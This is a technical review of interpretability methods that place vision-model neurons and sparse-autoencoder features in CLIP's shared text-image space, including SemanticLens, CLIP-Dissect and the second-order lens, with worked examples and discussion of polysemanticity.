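# Neurons and learned features in CLIP's text-image space: how they are placed there and what their clusters show

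## Units, concepts and CLIP's shared space

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a model released by OpenAI in 2021 that maps images and texts to vectors in one common space, so that a photograph of a dog lies closer to the words "a photo of a dog" than to "a photo of a bus". Researchers can use this space to match pictures with captions, and also for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. They take a small internal part of a vision model, such as a single neuron, and compute a vector in CLIP's space to represent it. *MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with an encoder trained for the purpose. This gives the neuron a position among words and images, so researchers can look up which words and other neurons lie near it.

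In this report, a unit is the neuron or learned feature (described below) under study. The target model is the network that contains the unit, which may be CLIP itself or a different network. The shared space is CLIP's common space for text and images. A unit embedding is the vector that represents a unit in that space, and a concept embedding is the vector that CLIP computes from a concept's name or description.

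### Neurons, directions and polysemantic units

A vision model passes an image through a stack of layers, and each layer turns its input into a list of numbers called the activation vector. A neuron is one entry in that list, and its activation is the value of that entry for a given image. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, a neuron has a map of activations, one for each location.

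In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well single neurons match concepts that people have words for. They used images in which objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours were already labelled, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the level that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded and marked the image regions above that level. They then compared these regions with the labelled regions for each concept, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. That threshold is lenient, but the ordering of networks by number of detectors held at other thresholds. Human raters also checked the labels this method assigned to neurons. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, they accepted 71% of these labels, compared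 with 91% of the labels that people had written for the same neurons.

Bau and colleagues tested whether other directions in activation space would do as well as neurons by randomly rotating the 256 axes of that AlexNet layer. The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could undo it, and the rotated network classifies images exactly as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In that layer, then, the neurons matched more concepts than randomly rotated axes did, and the network's ability to tell images apart did not guarantee that its axes would be interpretable.

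A neuron is only one possible direction in a layer's activation space. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that the basic elements of a network are features, which they defined as directions in this space, that is, weighted combinations of neurons. A feature often coincides with a single neuron, but not always. Their best-known evidence was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. They suggested that such neurons result from superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many neurons and so fits in more features than it has neurons.

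Polysemantic units are hard to place in the shared space because each unit gets only one vector. The vector for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars may land near "cat", which hides the response to cars, or between the two concepts, where the nearest word may describe neither.

Researchers now disagree about how common such units are. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* withdrew much of the interpretation that *Zoom In* had helped establish. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range, counted separately) have one main function. Cammarata presents the essay as a working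 hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single function.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied neurons by what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama language model adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the inputs that activate it, but it contributes the same thing in both cases. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This does not settle whether neurons in vision models are polysemantic, because the evidence comes from language models and does not rule out a neuron contributing different concepts on different occasions. It does show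 that a unit can have one meaning on the input side and another on the output side, so a method for placing units has to use one side or combine them.

### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are the wrong axes, one can try to learn better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned stock. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, introduced for language models, an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries becomes a code $z$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is usually several times $d$, and the code becomes an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

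$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ and computes one score for each of the $m$ features. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then adds up the survivors. Writing $w_i$ for column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $S$ for the set of surviving features, the second equation is

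$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, w_i.$$

The column $w_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the direction in the target model's activation space along which the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The reconstruction for an image of a husky might be the offset, plus 3.1 times a direction for fur, plus 1.2 times a direction for snow, and so on up to $k$ terms. Training minimizes the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Earlier SAEs also penalized the total size of the code to keep it sparse, which shrank every activation. Fixing $k$ keeps the code sparse without this penalty.

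*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses four features for every entry of the activation vector, with at most 64 active at a time. It starts the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and then updates the two separately, so they can come to differ. Each feature has an encoder row, which determines when it fires, and a decoder column, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. "The direction of a feature" usually means the decoder column.

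The training objective does not measure whether features correspond to concepts. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by scattering its features densely over the whole space, yet have no interesting structure. In practice too, better reconstruction can come with less coherent features. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on image embeddings from CLIP and two other vision models. On CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 in the ordinary top-k version increased the share of variance reconstructed from 0.775 to 0.873. But their monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, fell from 0.498 to 0.424. Even at $k = 32$,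 on average only 22% of the images that activated a feature came from its most frequent class. That figure overstates the mixing, because ImageNet treats more than a hundred dog breeds as separate classes, so a feature that responded only to dogs would score badly. Still, an SAE feature may not correspond to a concept, so researchers have to check whether it does.

### How CLIP's training shapes the shared space

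The usual measure of nearness between two vectors $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The vectors $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$ both have length 5, and their dot product is $12 + 12 = 24$, so their cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$. The vector $(6, 8)$ is twice as long as $a$ but points the same way, so its cosine with $a$ is 1. The vector $(4, -3)$ is at a right angle to $a$, so its cosine with $a$ is 0. Two dimensions are a poor guide to typical values, because in a space of 512 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

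CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each followed by a linear map into the shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs (they used 32,768) and computes the cosine between every image and every text, $N^2$ values in all. Only $N$ of these belong to true pairs. Let $u_n$ be the embedding of image $n$ and $v_n$ the embedding of its text. The loss is

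$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_n, v_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{\cos(u_n, v_m)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\cos(u_n, v_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{\cos(u_m, v_n)/\tau}}\right].$$

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the right text for image $n$ out of all the texts in the batch, and the second measures how well it picks the right image for text $n$. The loss is called a symmetric contrastive loss because it includes both directions. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the model discriminates. Radford and colleagues learned it during training and capped $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, a text with cosine 0.30 gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of one with cosine 0.25. The loss depends only on differences between cosines, so adding the same amount to every cosine in the batch doesn't change it. Training therefore gives a cosine of 0.3 no fixed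 meaning on its own.

Every cosine in the formula compares an image with a text, never two images or two texts. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) centres its criticism of how people use CLIP on this fact. If two captions describe the same photograph and each has a cosine of 0.8 with it, the cosine between the captions can be anything from 0.28 to 1. The loss doesn't constrain that value directly, though the other images in the training data constrain it indirectly. Image and text embeddings also settle in separate regions of the space, which researchers call the modality gap. Both facts matter when units are placed in the space, because people compare unit embeddings with concept embeddings and with each other.

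Training on text also affected CLIP's own neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found neurons in the image encoder that respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. OpenAI's summary describes one that fires for a picture of a spider, an image of the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, drawn or in costume. Another fires for both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers exploited it to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. They found no neuron for San Francisco, even though CLIP often recognizes photographs taken there, and guessed that the information might lie along a direction or in some more complicated shape.

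The Spider-Man neuron is hard to classify as polysemantic or not, because spiders and the superhero are different things that share a name, and people may count them as one concept or two. The neuron also shows that CLIP's image encoder uses text in a picture as evidence of its subject, so it can represent two images similarly because the same word appears in both.

### Three spaces, three kinds of distance

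A claim that two units are "close" can refer to any of three spaces, and the literature moves between them easily.

Distances between neurons are uninformative in the target model's activation space because each neuron is its own axis. Any two axes are at right angles, so their cosine is 0 whether the network is trained or random. SAE features can lie at any angle to one another, so the cosine between their decoder directions can be informative.

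The space of activation profiles has one axis per probing image. A researcher runs the target model on a fixed set of images and records each unit's activation on every image, so with 10,000 images each unit becomes a list of 10,000 numbers. Shi and colleagues explain that CLIP-Dissect, a 2023 method for labelling neurons, represents them this way. Two units are close in this space if they fire on the same images, so their closeness depends on which images are used. For example, a researcher might probe a neuron for dogs and a neuron for grass with two photographs of dogs on lawns, one of a cat on a sofa and one of a bus. Their profiles could be $(5, 4, 0, 0)$ and $(4, 5, 0, 0)$, with a cosine of 0.98. If a dog on a sofa and an empty lawn replace the cat and the bus, the profiles become $(5, 4, 5, 0)$ and $(4, 5, 0, 5)$, with a cosine of 0.61. The neurons themselves have not changed, and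 their cosine in activation space is 0 in both cases.

The axes of the shared space come from CLIP and have no connection with the target model's neurons unless the target model is CLIP. A unit therefore gets a position in the space only through a procedure that maps it there. The features of an SAE trained directly on CLIP's final image embeddings don't need this mapping, because their decoder directions already lie in the shared space.

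These distances may not agree, so their agreement has to be measured. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) compared two of them in a language model. It grouped SAE features once by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions and once by how often they fire together, then computed the mutual information between the two groupings. Features that often fired together tended to have similar decoder directions. This result doesn't show how either measure relates to distances in CLIP's space.

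When a researcher places a few hundred units of an image classifier in the shared space, the units for dogs may gather in one region and the units for vehicles in another. The classifier may have organized its units that way, but CLIP already separates dogs from vehicles. A procedure that builds the embeddings of dog units from CLIP's vectors for dog photographs will therefore put those units together however the classifier arranges or uses them. Selection can also produce a cluster, if the researcher picked units because they lay near the word "dog". How much the distances reveal about the classifier depends on how much of the clustering comes from CLIP, the placing procedure and the selection of units.

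## Placing a unit by the images that activate it

The simplest way to give a unit a vector in the shared space is to average CLIP's embeddings of the images that activate it most strongly. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) builds a set of tools on this average. SemanticLens needs no training or labelled images. It can put networks with different architectures into one space because it uses only information about which images, and which parts of them, activate each unit.

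### From top images to one vector

Dreyer and colleagues run the target model over a dataset and keep the images that activate each unit most. They crop these images because a neuron for dog snouts may fire on a photograph that is mostly lawn, and CLIP would embed the lawn along with the snout. They use Concept Relevance Propagation to trace a neuron's activation back through the network to the pixels that produced it, then crop away whatever has less than 1% of the highest relevance. The technique doesn't yet work for vision transformers, so for those they use an enlarged map of the neuron's activations.

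CLIP's image encoder $F$ then embeds each crop, and the mean of the results is the unit embedding:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} F(x),$$

where $E_k$ is the set of crops for unit $k$. In the ImageNet experiments this mean had settled by about 30 images. Neurons in the vision transformers can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so each of them gets two vectors, one from the images at each extreme.

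The formula doesn't use the neuron's weights or what later layers do with its activation, so two neurons with the same crops get the same vector, even if one of them has no effect on the network's output.

### Searching for units and labelling them

To search for a concept, a researcher embeds a word or an example image as a probe $p$ and ranks the units by

$$a(\vartheta_k, p) = \cos(\vartheta_k, p) - \cos(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_\varnothing).$$

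The vector $\vartheta_\varnothing$ is a "null" embedding. For text, it is the embedding of the prompt without the concept, such as "an image of a close up of". Some units lie close to any caption, and subtracting their cosine with the null embedding corrects for that. Suppose neuron A has a cosine of 0.28 with "watermark" and 0.26 with the null embedding, while neuron B has 0.25 and 0.20. The plain cosine ranks A first, but after the subtraction B ranks first, with a score of 0.05 to A's 0.02.

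Labelling uses the same score with a fixed list of words, and each unit gets the word that scores highest. For a given unit, the subtracted term is the same for every word, so it affects only whether the highest score passes the threshold for a label, not which word has that score. The threshold was 0.025 in one of the analyses.

Dreyer and colleagues tried the search on ResNet50v2, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The query "person" brought up one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin, and "watermark" brought up neurons for text laid over an image. These results are useful because a person can check them by looking at the images. But the search always ranks some neuron first, whether or not the network has learned the concept. Dreyer and colleagues read the neurons for harbours and ships returned by "Hamburg" as an abstract representation of the city,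 but a network that had learned only about harbours would give the same result.

Concluding that a network lacks a concept because no neuron matches it is also risky. Dreyer and colleagues found no neuron for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, and took this as a gap in the network's knowledge that more training data might fill. But the network could also represent the breeds along a direction that doesn't align with any single neuron, as Goh and colleagues suspected for San Francisco when they found no neuron for it in CLIP.

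### A map of ResNet50v2

Dreyer and colleagues used MobileCLIP, a lighter successor to CLIP, to place all 2,048 neurons in the last layer before ResNet50v2's output, with 50 images for each neuron. They then reduced the result to two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep near neighbours together. Neurons for animals cluster on one side of the map and neurons for transport in the middle. The most common label is "dog", with 146 neurons, followed by "insect" with 34, "food" with 32 and "bird" with 31.

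Much of the dog count follows from the data and the list of labels rather than from the network itself. Dog breeds make up about 12% of ImageNet's classes (118 of 1,000), whereas dog neurons make up 7% of the layer. The list of labels contains "dog" but no breeds, while for birds it contains "bird" and also "chicken", "duck", "goose", "turkey", "penguin" and "ostrich". The bird count therefore excludes a neuron for ducks, while the dog count includes a neuron for poodles.

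The colours on the map show how similar each neuron's vector is to words such as "animal" and "vehicle". The colours should match the positions of the points, since both come from CLIP.

A more informative finding is that, on a similar map of the older ResNet50, a group of neurons for Chinese text sits apart from everything else. Some ImageNet photographs happen to contain Chinese text because of where they came from, and a classifier can learn to use it as a clue. The map led researchers to something nobody had put there on purpose, which they could confirm by looking at the images.

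### Clarity, redundancy and polysemanticity

An average can come from thirty pictures of one thing or from thirty pictures with nothing in common. Dreyer and colleagues measure the difference with what they call clarity, the mean cosine between pairs of a unit's embedded crops $v_1, \dots, v_n$:

$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\|\bar v\|^2 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

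Here $\bar v$ is the mean of the crops' embeddings after scaling each to length 1. The second form shows that a coherent set of images has a longer mean than an incoherent set. Cosine similarity ignores this length, so a map that places each unit as a point doesn't show how coherent the unit's images are unless it also reports clarity.

Blurred averages can even form clusters of their own. All image embeddings share a component, since they occupy one region of the space. Say this component gives any two unrelated photographs a cosine of 0.5. If two neurons each have 30 unrelated photographs as their top images, their averages have a cosine of

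$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5/30} \approx 0.97.$$

The two neurons look almost identical because neither set of images has a theme, so averaging has cancelled nearly everything except the shared component.

Redundancy is the average closeness of each of $m$ units to its nearest neighbour:

$$I_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_{j \neq k}\,\cos(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j).$$

Larger networks such as ResNet101 scored higher on this measure, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest that spare neurons make a network more robust. Some of the increase would come from size alone, because a unit with more possible neighbours tends to have a closer nearest neighbour. Dreyer and colleagues also warn that units with similar vectors may have different functions, such as detecting the stripes of a zebra and those of a striped fish.

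For polysemanticity, a standard clustering algorithm splits a unit's crops into $h$ groups, the embeddings in each group are summed, and the measure is 1 minus the clarity of these sums. Dreyer and colleagues use $h = 2$, and then the formula reduces to

$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos(s_1, s_2),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two sums. This picks up something that clarity misses. Take a neuron with 15 identical crops of one thing and 15 of another, at right angles to the first. Its clarity is 0.48. A neuron whose 30 crops all have a cosine of 0.48 with one another has the same clarity, but its images share a loose theme. The polysemanticity of the first neuron is 1 and that of the second is 0.07. In user studies these measures and human judgements had correlations above 0.74.

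### Comparing networks

Because every network's units end up in the same space, Dreyer and colleagues can measure how much of network $M$ has a counterpart in network $N$:

$$S_{M \to N} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\vartheta \in M}\max_{\vartheta' \in N}\cos(\vartheta, \vartheta').$$

The score depends on the direction. If $N$ has a close match for every unit of $M$ and also a thousand units with no close match in $M$, $S_{M \to N}$ is high and $S_{N \to M}$ is lower.

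ResNet50v2 has the same architecture as ResNet50 but had more extensive training and is more accurate. Both have neurons for birds. ResNet50 has a neuron for mop-like texture and uses it to recognize both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. ResNet50v2 has a neuron for the Komondor alone. It also has more neurons labeled as whole animals than ResNet50 does, and fewer labeled as animal parts.

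The measures also varied with architecture and training. ResNets had clearer neurons than vision transformers, and narrow networks such as ResNet18 were more polysemantic. When Dreyer and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the total size of the activations, the neurons became clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the neurons of one network (VGG-13) clearer but more redundant, and had little effect on two ResNets. These comparisons are more reliable than the map because CLIP's biases affect all the networks alike, although a network whose neurons respond to something CLIP represents poorly will still score as unclear.

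### CLIP-Dissect: a label without a vector

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) also uses CLIP to label neurons, but without placing them in the shared space. It records a neuron's activation on each image in a probing set, then computes the similarity between CLIP's embedding of each image and the text embedding of each candidate concept. The neuron's label is the concept whose similarities across the images best match the neuron's activations.

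The choice of fit strongly affects which label a neuron gets. Take the dog neuron from the earlier example, with activations $(5, 4, 0, 0)$ on two dogs on lawns, a cat on a sofa and a bus. Let the profile of "dog" be $(0.30, 0.29, 0.20, 0.15)$ and that of "grass" be $(0.26, 0.27, 0.14, 0.16)$. "Dog" is more similar to both of the images that activate the neuron, yet the cosine with the neuron's profile is 0.85 for "dog" and 0.86 for "grass". The images that don't activate the neuron cause this, because the cat looks somewhat like a dog and not at all like grass. Oikarinen and Weng suspected this weakness in cosine similarity and tested it on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where the right label is the name of the class. Cosine labelled 15.9% of them correctly.

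Their preferred measure labelled 95.0% correctly. It builds on weighted pointwise mutual information, which scores a concept $t$ against the set $B_k$ of images that activate neuron $k$ most:

$$\text{score}(t, k) = \sum_{x \in B_k}\log p(t \mid x) - \lambda \log p(t).$$

$p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to concept $t$ as the caption for image $x$, out of the whole list of concepts. The second term lowers the score of concepts that match the top images of every neuron in the layer.

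This turns out to be closer to SemanticLens than it looks. CLIP computes $p(t \mid x)$ by multiplying the cosine by a constant $a$, exponentiating, and dividing by a total $Z_x$ over all concepts. The first term is therefore

$$\sum_{x \in B_k}\log p(t \mid x) = a\sum_{x \in B_k}\cos(x, t) - \sum_{x \in B_k}\log Z_x,$$

and the last sum is the same for every concept. So the first term ranks concepts by their average cosine with the top images. That is also how SemanticLens ranks them, if the image embeddings have equal length and the crops are the same. What CLIP-Dissect adds is the penalty on concepts that fit everything.

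The final version, SoftWPMI, gives each of the top 100 images a weight $w_x$, which falls from 0.998 to 0.97, and replaces $p(t \mid x)$ with $1 + w_x(p(t \mid x) - 1)$. This value can't fall below $1 - w_x$, which limits how much an image that doesn't fit a concept can lower the concept's score. That should help concepts that fit only some of a neuron's images.

Labels are harder to check for neurons inside a network because these neurons have no class names to compare them with. When two evaluators compared the labels of 500 such neurons with the images that activated them most, the average score was equivalent to a good match for 65.5% of the neurons. For the most interpretable neurons, the labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only loosely related. A vector averaged from 30 images has the same limitation because it describes the unit only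 at its strongest activations.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the two methods by generating 40 synthetic images for each label and measuring how strongly they activated the neuron. They rescaled the result so that the least activating label in the list scores 0 and the most activating scores 1. The comparison covered 200 neurons in each of five networks. It also included INVERT, a method that relies on labelled images, and random labels as a baseline. The lists of labels came from three datasets: Paco covers objects and their parts, Broden adds textures and colours, and the ImageNet list consists of class names. The results for two of the networks were:

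| Method | ResNet50v2: Paco | ResNet50v2: Broden | ResNet50v2: ImageNet | VGG-13: Paco | VGG-13: Broden | VGG-13: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| INVERT | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| SemanticLens | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

SemanticLens did best on object parts, probably because it crops the images. With the other two lists, it did worst of the three methods on VGG-13. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that VGG neurons are less interpretable, which makes their averages diffuse. SemanticLens was also more sensitive to the choice of CLIP model. Its mean score ranged from 0.49 to 0.54 across three CLIP models, while CLIP-Dissect's stayed between 0.58 and 0.59.

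### What the average does to a polysemantic unit

Suppose half of a unit's top images point along $v_1$ and half along $v_2$, two directions of length 1 at a right angle to each other. Their mean is $(v_1 + v_2)/2$, which has length 0.71. Its cosine with each of the two true concepts is $0.5/0.71 = 0.71$. Now take a third concept $c$ that has a cosine of 0.6 with both. Its cosine with the mean is

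$$\frac{\tfrac12(0.6) + \tfrac12(0.6)}{0.71} = 0.85,$$

so $c$ wins the label although no image shows it. Any concept with a cosine above 0.5 to both would have won.

Real cosines between images and words are much lower than these, but the same thing happens, because the concept closest to the mean is the one with the highest average similarity to the images. If "cat" has a cosine of 0.30 with the cat images and 0.14 with the car images, its average is 0.22, and "car" may have the same figures in reverse. A vague word with a cosine of 0.23 with both sets of images is then closer to the mean than either "cat" or "car".

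When the mixture is uneven, the label is right for most of the images but misses the second concept. With 80% of the images along $v_1$ and 20% along $v_2$, for example, the mean has a cosine of 0.97 with $v_1$ and 0.24 with $v_2$.

A label is sometimes correct even though none of the images show the concept it names. Oikarinen and Weng labelled output neurons using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with no dogs or birds, and named the exact breed for 46 of the 118 dog neurons. They identified a heron neuron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP can infer the missing concept from its partial resemblance to several images, but in the polysemantic case the same kind of inference produces a wrong label. A reader can't distinguish the two cases by the label alone.

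The usual remedy is to split the images into groups before averaging. O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) proposed clustering a neuron's top images by the activations they produce across the whole layer and giving each cluster its own direction. In the example above, each group's mean would have a cosine of 1 with its own concept and 0.6 with $c$. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) instead splits a neuron by circuit, meaning the earlier parts of the network that drive it in each case. The resulting "virtual" neurons were better separated in a CLIP-based test than groups made from activations.

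Whether a unit counts as a mixture depends on how its images are split. Clustering in CLIP's space would divide the images for ResNet50's mop neuron into dogs and mops, because CLIP represents them as different things, even though the neuron may be a single texture detector within ResNet50. An algorithm set to find two groups will also find them in a coherent unit, so researchers have to choose how far apart the groups must be before the unit gets two vectors.

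### How common are polysemantic neurons?

If few neurons are polysemantic, averaging the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate a neuron will usually be enough to place it. For years, most researchers assumed that many neurons were polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and the median neuron in its small language model scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for interpretability.

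Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the cause of polysemanticity, the small networks should instead have been the most polysemantic, since they had the fewest neurons. Many of the remaining odd combinations came from neurons that had extended their range step by step. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so anyone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic.

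This conflicts with Dreyer and colleagues' explanation that ResNet18 is highly polysemantic because too many concepts share too few neurons. Their measure can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a broad neuron that responds to one property of many objects will score high if CLIP puts those objects far apart, and so will a neuron that combines objects at random. Watching neurons form, or tracing what drives them, could separate the two cases.

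In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced what activates neurons in a language model. They grouped the situations in which a neuron fires by the upstream neurons that activate it and the downstream neurons that use its output. Most neurons had a single such group, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others, but some were polysemantic. The strongest firings were also the easiest to describe. If vision models behave the same way, this supports SemanticLens's approach of using only the images that activate a unit most strongly.

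Tigges and colleagues base part of their case on sparsity. In the model they studied, setting the weakest 92.2% of the relevant activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest model in the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, still far above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, while the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) grew about twentyfold. These results are a good reason not to generalize from one model, but they don't show how many meanings each neuron has, because the test only measures how many neurons take part at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons described a language model's computations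 as sparsely as SAE features did, which weakens one argument for replacing neurons with learned features.

The low rate of mixing that Shone and Dunlap reported applies only to a neuron's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron in a language model always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so its inputs change only the amount and sign of what it adds. If a vision model has neurons with a consistent output but no obvious theme in their top inputs, averaging their top images will put them in the wrong place, because what those images have in common is the neuron's output.

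## Placing a unit by its effect on the model's output

Researchers can also place a unit by its effect on the model's output rather than by the images that activate it. This is easiest when the target model is CLIP, because CLIP's output is already a vector in the shared space. What a unit adds to that output is therefore also a vector in the space, which researchers can compare directly with text embeddings.

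### Why the direct and total effects miss neurons

Many versions of CLIP use a vision transformer as the image encoder. It cuts the image into patches and keeps one vector, called a token, for each patch, plus a "class token" that becomes the output. In each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and then an MLP, a small network that contains the neurons, processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the tokens, so the final class token is a sum of everything the layers have added to it. A linear map $P$ turns this into a sum of vectors in the shared space.

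In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this sum to describe attention heads with text, and found heads that specialize in colours, shapes, counting or locations. They learned little about neurons from this method. When they replaced everything the MLPs add directly to the output with its average over many images, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.2% to 67.0% in the smallest of three models, and by less in the other two. So a neuron's direct effect is nearly the same for every image.

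The total effect is also misleading. Researchers measure it by fixing a neuron's activation at its average and recording how the output changes. Other neurons often carry the same information, and later layers can compensate for its loss, so a neuron may seem unimportant when it isn't.

### The second-order lens

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore measured a path between these two extremes, from a neuron through the later attention heads to the output. Let $p_i(I)$ be the neuron's activation on token $i$ of image $I$, and let $w$ be its output weights. The neuron adds $p_i(I)\,w$ to token $i$. In a later layer $l'$, head $h$ multiplies the token by a matrix $W^{l',h}$ and adds a share $a_i^{l',h}(I)$ of the result to the class token. Applying $P$ and summing over the tokens, heads and layers after the neuron's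 own layer $l$ gives the second-order effect:

$$\phi(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\Big[\sum_i p_i(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\Big]\,P\,W^{l',h}\,w.$$

The bracket is a single number that depends on the image. The vector after it depends only on the model's weights. (The formula omits a normalization step, which the experiments include.)

For example, suppose a neuron has activations of 2 and 1 on two patches. If head A gives these patches weights of 0.3 and 0.1, its bracket is $2(0.3) + 1(0.1) = 0.7$. If head B gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.2, its bracket is 0.4. The effect is 0.7 times A's vector plus 0.4 times B's. The proportions could be reversed on another image, so a neuron doesn't necessarily push the output in the same direction every time.

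One direction per neuron was enough for ImageNet classification. For each neuron, Gandelsman and colleagues took the images with the largest effects and computed the first principal component $r$ of those effects, the direction along which they vary most. When they replaced the effect of every neuron in a layer with a multiple of its $r$ plus a constant, ImageNet accuracy barely changed. In layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP, this direction accounted for 48% of the variance in the second-order effects, compared with 11% for the total effects. About half of the second-order variance therefore lies in other directions, which may matter for tasks other than ImageNet.

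The effects were also concentrated in a few images. Gandelsman and colleagues found that replacing a neuron's effect with its average made little difference on most images, but accuracy dropped significantly when they did this only for the 100 images with the largest effects. They concluded that each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images.

Replacing all the total effects in layer 9 with their averages left accuracy at 52.3%, while doing the same to the second-order effects left it at 29.6%. The second replacement changes the final sum, so no later layer can compensate. The lens therefore measures what a neuron contributes, which can be more than CLIP would lose if the neuron were removed.

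The direction $r$ can serve as a unit's embedding, but its sign is arbitrary because it is a principal component. Gandelsman and colleagues use the absolute value of the dot product when they rank neurons against a text. Anyone who plots these directions has to fix the sign first, or a neuron that pushes the output towards "dog" may land on the opposite side of the space from "dog".

### From a direction to a set of words

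Instead of giving each neuron the nearest word, Gandelsman and colleagues approximate its direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings:

$$r \approx \sum_{j} \gamma_j\, M_{\text{text}}(t_j),$$

where $M_{\text{text}}$ is CLIP's text encoder and only $m$ of the weights $\gamma_j$ are nonzero. An algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit chooses the text that best matches the direction, then the text that best matches what remains, and so on, recalculating all the weights each time.

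This can correct the false label from the earlier example, where a mixture of two concepts $v_1$ and $v_2$ lay closest to a third concept $c$. The algorithm would choose $c$ first, but once it had also chosen $v_1$ and $v_2$, they would reproduce the mixture exactly and the weight of $c$ would fall to zero.

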